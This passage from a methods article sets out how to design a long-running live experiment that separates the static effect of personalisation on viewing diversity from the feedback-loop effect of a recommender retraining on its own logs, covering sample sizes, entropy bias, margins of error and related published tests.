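| Q | Personal feed | Clicks in all four arms | 1.40 | 1.34 |

R, S and Q start with the same model, so their entropy is the same in week 1. The gap between R and P, −0.10, is the static effect of personalisation. By week 12, S has fallen 0.09 below R. These two arms differ only in that S learns from its own choices, so −0.09 is the loop effect. The two effects add up to −0.19, the full gap between S and P. A one-week test of S against P would measure only the static effect.

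Arms P and R also show seasonal effects. If a holiday lowered every user's entropy by 0.05, entropy would fall in all four arms, but the differences between them would stay the same.

Arm Q follows the standard practice of training on pooled logs, so behaviour in one arm can affect recommendations in another. If the platform also trained R on the pooled logs, R would be a copy of Q and would end at 1.34, because its training data would include the increasingly narrow clicks from S. The loop effect would then appear to be −0.03 and the static effect −0.16, so two thirds of the loop's effect would be wrongly attributed to personalisation.

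A switchback test, which alternates all users between two systems, could not replace these arms because the effect to measure here is the carry-over from one period to the next. Brennan and colleagues mention that switchback tests avoid interference within each period but work poorly when there is such carry-over.

### Keeping arm R free of the loop

People in arm R still watch a personal feed, so the platform has to put the random videos into it, say in one slot out of ten. If only R's users had random slots, those slots alone would make their viewing more varied. All four arms should therefore have the same share of random slots, and the entropy figures should leave out plays from those slots.

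A recommender can also learn from its own choices between weekly training runs, because many models read a user's latest plays each time they build a feed. If R's model did this, a football clip it recommended on Monday could lead to more football on Tuesday, even if its training data were random. To prevent this, R should read only the user's responses to random slots. That is practical on an app where people see 400 videos a day, 40 of them random, but hardly practical on a film service where they choose one title an evening.

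The popularity list can create a feedback loop too. In the music download experiment, ranking songs by past downloads made early leads grow, so P should instead rank videos by how often people play them in the random slots.

The length of the training window also affects how much of the loop the test captures. Suppose S's model trained on a year of the platform's old logs plus the clicks from its own arm, with each week counting equally. After 12 weeks, its own arm's clicks would make up only 19 per cent of the data. With a four-week window, from week 5 onwards S would train only on clicks from its own arm.

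Arm R does not remove every kind of loop. If watching football makes someone keener on football, she will also play more of the random football videos, and R's model will learn from that. The same happens in S. The difference between S and R therefore measures only the part of the loop in which the system's choices limit the data it can learn from. Measuring changes in people's tastes requires a further check after the test.

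### Why a frozen model is a poor substitute

Replacing R with a model that stops learning in week 1 would take far fewer resources, but it would not isolate the loop's effect. The frozen model can't learn from its own output, but it also has no data on videos that appear after week 1 and doesn't reflect later changes in what people want. By week 12 it is three months out of date, so it could differ from S for that reason as well as because of the loop.

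The error could make the loop effect look too small or too large. If the frozen model fell back on hits whenever it had no data, its users' entropy might drop to 1.33, and the loop effect would appear to be −0.02. If its predictions became so vague that it showed a bit of everything, entropy might rise to 1.45, and the effect would appear to be −0.14. Netflix's frozen control has the same problem if its models stopped learning.

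Freezing does less harm in a short test. For three days, Oh and colleagues froze all five of the advertising models they compared. Even so, they list as a limitation that their reference model could not adapt as the market changed.

### Equal data and the cost of random videos

With one random slot in ten, R's model learns from 40 showings per user per day, while S's users generate 360 ordinary ones. If S trained on all of them, S and R would differ in the amount of training data as well as its source. A model with less data may favour hits more, as assumed in the Netflix model. That would make R's recommendations narrower and hide part of the loop effect. The platform should therefore train S on a random 40 of its 360 showings, and Q on a sample of the same size from the pooled logs.

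Equal numbers of showings still don't give equal information. If people play 30 per cent of recommended videos and 10 per cent of random ones, 40 showings produce 12 plays for S and four for R. R would need 120 random showings a day to match S's plays. An easier check is to run a second version of S on a third of the data. If its entropy hardly differs from that of the main S arm, the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap between S and R.

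Both arms would also learn from far less data than the platform's real recommender, so the loop effect measured in the experiment might differ from the one ordinary users experience.

In the model by Zielnicki and colleagues, replacing all of Netflix's recommendations with random ones cut engagement by 16 per cent. If the loss were proportional, making one slot in ten random would cut engagement by about 1.6 per cent, more than four times what Netflix gained in viewing hours from two months of improvements. With 5 per cent of users in the test, the loss across the whole service would be about 0.08 per cent. Random recommendations also produce few plays. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that choosing the right viewers for a title matters seven times as much as merely showing it.

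The platform could save money by drawing the random videos from the few hundred that its recommender already considers suitable for the user. But the recommender learned which videos to consider from earlier clicks, so any video it had wrongly dropped would also be missing from R's data.

The engineering may cost more than the lost viewing. Separating the training data and balancing the traffic can be prohibitively expensive at scale, according to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*.

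### How many users

The number of users needed in each arm is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of entropy across users and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from the usual standards of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. To meet both, δ must be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference in mean entropy between two arms. That standard error is √(2σ²/n), so n must be 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or about 16σ²/δ².

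With σ = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, n is 57,600 users per arm, or 230,400 in all. Halving δ quadruples n. Detecting the invented loop effect of −0.09 would take only about 700 users per arm, but real changes in diversity are often much smaller. In the Kuaishou test of *ConAlign*, one diversity measure rose by 0.097 per cent. The same proportional change in an entropy of 1.40 would be about 0.0014, and detecting it would take nearly three million users per arm.

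Adjusting for each person's entropy from before the test can reduce the required sample size, n. If the earlier score has a correlation of ρ with the later one, the adjustment multiplies n by 1 − ρ². Spotify listeners' diversity scores had a correlation of 0.56 from one year to the next, and a correlation that strong would cut n from 57,600 to about 39,500.

The formula leaves out the chance drift that a whole arm shares when it depends on one model, as in the simulation of weighted training data. If τ is the typical size of that drift, and each arm has m separately trained models, the variance of the arm's average is

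σ²/n + τ²/m

Suppose τ is 0.02. If each arm has 57,600 users and one model, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 0.08 rather than 0.01. With ten models per arm, it is about 0.03. But each model would then learn from only 5,760 users, so the arms would need to be much larger than the formula suggests.

The platform can estimate τ by running two copies of S on separate logs and measuring how far they drift apart. An A/A test, which gives both groups the same system, doesn't measure τ if the groups also share a model, but it is a good way to check that the groups are comparable. Kuaishou ran one for seven days before the *ConAlign* test.

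### Measures that depend on how much people watch

Measured entropy rises with the number of videos a person plays, even if her taste stays the same. A viewer who likes four categories equally and picks among them at random has a true entropy of 1.39. Her measured entropy is always 0 after one play, and it averages 0.52 after two plays, 1.22 after ten and 1.37 after a hundred.

If arm S got her to watch 12 videos instead of 10, her average score would rise by about 0.03. This increase is three times the difference the test is supposed to detect, and it would partly hide a real narrowing.

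One solution is to calculate each person's entropy from the same number of randomly drawn plays, say ten. Another is to measure the chance that two of a person's plays, drawn at random, belong to different categories. If her plays are independent, this measure is the same on average whether she plays two videos or 200.

Both methods leave out people who play too little, and the recommender affects who those people are. This is the same selection problem as in Spotify's podcast test. The platform should choose its sample based on people's activity before the test and report how many people in each arm stop watching.

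Measures of a whole arm have a similar problem, as the retailer's category figures showed. If a catalogue has 1,000 equally popular videos, the true Gini coefficient is 0 and the true HHI is 0.001.

| Plays in the arm | Distinct videos played | Measured Gini | Measured HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.52 | 0.0020 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 0.25 | 0.0012 |

When two arms differ only in size, the larger one looks much less concentrated. Making the arms equal in size doesn't fully solve this, because people in one arm may watch more. A fairer comparison repeatedly draws the same number of plays from each arm and averages the results. The HHI, which is the chance that two randomly drawn plays are of the same video, can also be corrected directly. Counting only pairs of plays by different people removes most of the error.

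### Margins of error for Gini and HHI

The jackknife is one way to estimate a margin of error for a measure that gives a single number per arm. The platform divides the arm's users at random into k buckets and recalculates the measure k times, leaving out a different bucket each time. If θⱼ is the result without bucket j and θ̄ is the average of the k results, the standard error is

SE = √[ (k − 1)/k · Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ̄)² ]

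Suppose there are 20 buckets and the 20 HHIs typically differ from their average by 0.0001. The standard error is then 0.0001 × √19, or about 0.0004. It is larger than the spread among the HHIs because any two of them share most of their users.

The main alternative is the bootstrap, which should resample whole buckets or whole users. A person's plays resemble one another, so treating each play as independent would make the margin of error too small. Oh and colleagues resampled clusters 10,000 times to get their margins of error.

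The jackknife has an advantage over the bootstrap for the Gini coefficient. A bootstrap sample contains some people two or three times and leaves out about a third, so it covers fewer videos than the real arm and looks more concentrated. The jackknife leaves out one bucket in 20 at a time, which changes the arm much less.

Neither method captures the chance drift of a shared model, so each bucket, or each group of buckets, still needs its own.

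### How long to run it

Sigerson and colleagues report that industry tests typically last between three days and three months, so 12 weeks is long but within the usual range. They also report that a change in content ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If each further month closed half of the remaining gap, a two-week test would capture 28 per cent of the final effect and a 12-week test 86 per cent. If the loop effect followed the same curve, the −0.09 at week 12 would end up at about −0.105. But the one-month figure is for how often people come back, and the variety of what they watch may change faster or slower.

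YouTube tested more diverse home-page recommendations for more than four months, and the gain in daily viewers kept growing, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Most of the experts they consulted thought that effects seldom change sign over time, though they named changes to content quality as an exception. For example, when YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdback group.

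Convergence can be slower still when people join and leave. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a system in which new users arrive every period and existing users are more likely to leave when recommendations suit them badly. In one example, a new algorithm improves recommendations by 75 per cent for a previously badly served group and makes them 6.25 per cent worse for a larger, well-served group. The first group grows quickly, while the second shrinks slowly.

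The total number of users rises at first, stays above its old level until the seventh period and then settles about 3.5 per cent below it. The system takes around 50 periods to stabilise. If a period is a month, as on a service with monthly billing, a six-month test would show a gain from an algorithm that loses users in the long run. Ma's model has only four types of user and no measure of diversity, but the same process could change an arm's average entropy without changing anyone's viewing. If people with broad tastes left S faster than R, the remaining users would make S look narrower.

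A long test should therefore keep adding new users to the arms as they sign up, and report results for new and existing users separately. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests overrepresent highly active people, because they miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. A twelve-week test would include many more occasional users.

### After the test

A post-period, in which all arms get the same system, can show how much the users themselves have changed. Personal feeds would still differ with people's histories, as they did after the sleep-reminder campaign, so everyone should first get the popularity list, which ignores history, for a few weeks. If former S users then have an entropy of 1.47 and former P users 1.50, the 0.03 gap comes from changed tastes or habits. This probably underestimates the change, since a shared list gives people little room to show how their tastes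 differ.

In the second step, everyone gets the same personal recommender, which can read their full history. If the gap widens to 0.08, the extra 0.05 comes mainly from the records the test left in people's accounts. This would show how long a narrow log keeps a feed narrow after the system that produced it is removed.

Without such a check, changes in users and changes in models are easy to confuse. *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022) describes four-week live tests of a training method that hides a random number of each user's latest items, so that the model pays more attention to older interests. Users' enjoyment rose gradually during the tests relative to the control arm. The paper attributes the rise to users changing in response to the recommendations. But the models in both arms trained continuously on new data, and an improving model could have produced the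 same trend.

### The closest published tests

No published live test appears to have used this four-arm design with diversity as its outcome. Live tests of feedback loops are rare. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tried a correction for bias over repeated retraining or in a live test. Ten of the 24 included a live test, and seven of those ten reported only performance measures such as click rates.

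The recency dropout tests come close to measuring the loop's effect in that they let models retrain for a month and measured diversity. The number of different topics that people engaged with rose by 0.07 per cent on the home page of a Google-scale service and by 3.03 per cent on its short-form service, where the method hid many more items. But the paper does not specify whether each arm trained on its own data, and no arm ran without a loop. The tests therefore show that one training method gives more variety than another, but they do not measure how much the loop narrows what people see under either method.

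The advertising test by Oh and colleagues had counterparts to S and Q. To build their reference model, they gave the new model all the traffic for two days and deleted every other model's data from its log. For the next two days the old and new models shared the traffic, which produced the mixed log for the other models. People clicked on 1.19 per cent of adverts from the reference model and 3.13 per cent of those from the model with the full mixed log. The experiment had no counterpart to R and did not measure diversity. The company kept it small to limit lost revenue.

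The contrast between R and S has a precedent in existing data. *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) compares a random log with the log a recommender would have collected by itself. The random log came from Yahoo's front page, where Yahoo had shown news articles at random. To get the second log, the researchers replayed these records through a recommender and kept only the cases where the random article matched the recommender's choice.

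They trained new models on each log and scored them on held-out clicks from the same log, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. One standard model scored 0.22 with random data and 0.85 with data that a recommender of the same type had collected. A recommender's own log can therefore make a model look far better than it is. When the recommender sometimes chose lower-scoring articles, its log covered a wider range of them and this distortion shrank, although most models' scores fell. The readers in these records never saw the recommender's choices, so the replay shows how the log narrows but not how people respond to the recommendations.

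The nearest live equivalent is Google's comparison of models trained on logs with and without exploration. It measured satisfaction, but counting the topics each group of users watched would have given a rough estimate of the loop's effect on diversity.
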